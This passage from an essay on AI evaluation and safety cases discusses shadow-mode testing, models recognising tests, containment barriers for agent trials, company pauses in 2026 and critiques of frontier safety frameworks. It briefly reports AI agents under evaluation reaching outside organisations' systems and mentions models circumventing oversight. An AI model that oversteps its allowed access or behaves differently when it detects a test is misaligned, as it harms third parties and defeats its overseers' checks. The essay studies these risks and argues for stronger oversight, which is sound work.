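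The plant's owner can reduce the problem by running the adviser in shadow mode, where it receives the same live alarms, in the same format, as it would in service, so its input contains no sign of a test. Serious emergencies will be rare during the trial, but the owner can replay past ones through the same connection. The testers should keep the original wording of the operators' questions, including the spelling mistakes, and update the dates.

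The maker of a public model has a harder task because users' requests vary so much. It can replay real requests if users agree, but it cannot safely wait for a real user to ask for help with something catastrophic. It has to invent those requests, and they are the ones a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

### When a test causes harm

Tests of machines have long put bystanders at risk; a ship on trial can hit a kayak, for example. With most machines, people can see the danger and keep others away. But people can't see where a software test ends, and those it affects may not know it is taking place. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached the systems of outside organisations that had not agreed to take part.

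The companies responded by stopping some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training for the latest models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

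OpenAI had already tightened its test conditions in August. Reuters reported that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the strengthened controls. Pausing work that falls short of the controls is a sensible rule, similar to the entry conditions of a staged trial.

Like a sea trial, a test of an AI agent needs protection that does not depend on the system being tested. Engineers should assume that the agent will try something unexpected, and should check the barriers around it with ordinary security tests before the trial starts. An AI company has to rely more on barriers than the organisers of a sea trial do, because it cannot warn everyone on the internet the way they would warn local sailors. It should also agree beforehand whom to call if the barriers fail.

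Stronger barriers can make test results less reliable, because an agent that cannot reach any real website may find more signs that its surroundings are artificial. The companies could begin with full isolation and then add careful copies of outside services, which would make the tests look more realistic without exposing anyone. Pausing all evaluation for a long time would be a mistake, since people would keep using the existing models while nobody looked for their faults.

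### The argument over safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby drew on their experience with aircraft and nuclear plants to examine frontier safety frameworks, in which companies and governments set out how they will manage the risks of advanced models. None of the frameworks they examined in 2024 mentioned specifications for the whole system or protective components around the model. The frameworks relied on methods such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on adjusting the model when it did. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such tests give very low confidence, and they compare this kind of fix to a fox guarding a henhouse.

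They also think further testing of the model may address the wrong step. By their account, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that did not cover a hazard, as with the 737 MAX. A model could likewise refuse every forbidden request in a company's test set and still cause harm through a use nobody considered.

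Bloomfield and Rushby's other main complaint is that the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 concentrated on catastrophes caused by malicious users. They want developers to consider ordinary mistakes as well, because a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people experience it. They suggest taking some representative uses, such as medicine or a chemical plant, through all eight steps. This seems a good compromise for a developer that cannot list every use, although the results would apply only to customers whose use resembles one of the examples.

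Some frameworks have since become broader. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also covers certain risks from models that circumvent oversight within the company. It still concentrates on catastrophic and systemic risks, so if a model gave bad advice to one plant's operators, the plant would have to deal with it.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs continue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It deliberately left out the downstream companies that build products on the models, although those companies know the most about how people will use them.

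A training run avoids much of this difficulty because the company knows the environment. It owns or rents the computers, controls their connections and employs the people in charge. The company could claim in a safety case that no agent in training can reach an outside system, and its engineers could support that claim with conventional security tests. They could also name the event that would stop the run. The company would find it much harder to support a claim that the finished model will be safe for the public, because that model does not exist yet. Keeping the two claims in separate documents would help prevent readers from treating good evidence for the first as support for the second.

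Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has criticised AI companies for borrowing the language of her field. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods and terms with poorly defined alternatives. They fear this lowers the standard of evidence, particularly for military uses. In their view, the public should debate how much risk to accept, as societies did with nuclear power, instead of leaving the decision to the industry.

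The term "safety case" can mislead because of its reputation in other industries. A reader who knows that nuclear plants have safety cases may assume that an AI company's safety case has similar support, such as failure rates, known operating limits and an inspector who can refuse approval, when it may contain only red-teaming results and the developer's opinion. Safety cases can mislead people even in an industry that has used them for years, as the Nimrod aircraft's did.

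One reply is to improve the method and still call the result a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) set out to rethink the foundations of frontier safety cases. They define a safety case as applying to a given context, so a document about a model with no stated use is at best part of one. The plant's owner could write a complete safety case, using the maker's document as evidence about the model as one component.

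Bloomfield and Rushby also support the method, provided that people use it sceptically. They want each case to record doubts about its claims, and each doubt to be either refuted or openly accepted as a remaining risk. They also recommend counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. This answers part of Khlaaf's criticism, since a company that followed the advice would have to show how weak its evidence was. Their advice does not settle who decides how much risk is acceptable, and a company could still describe a serious risk honestly and then accept it on everyone else's behalf.

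Khlaaf is right about any document that only its author can reject. For a frontier training run, the company could call the document a risk assessment until an outside body has the access to test its claims and the power to stop the run. Readers who saw the name "safety case" would then know that an outside body could have done both.
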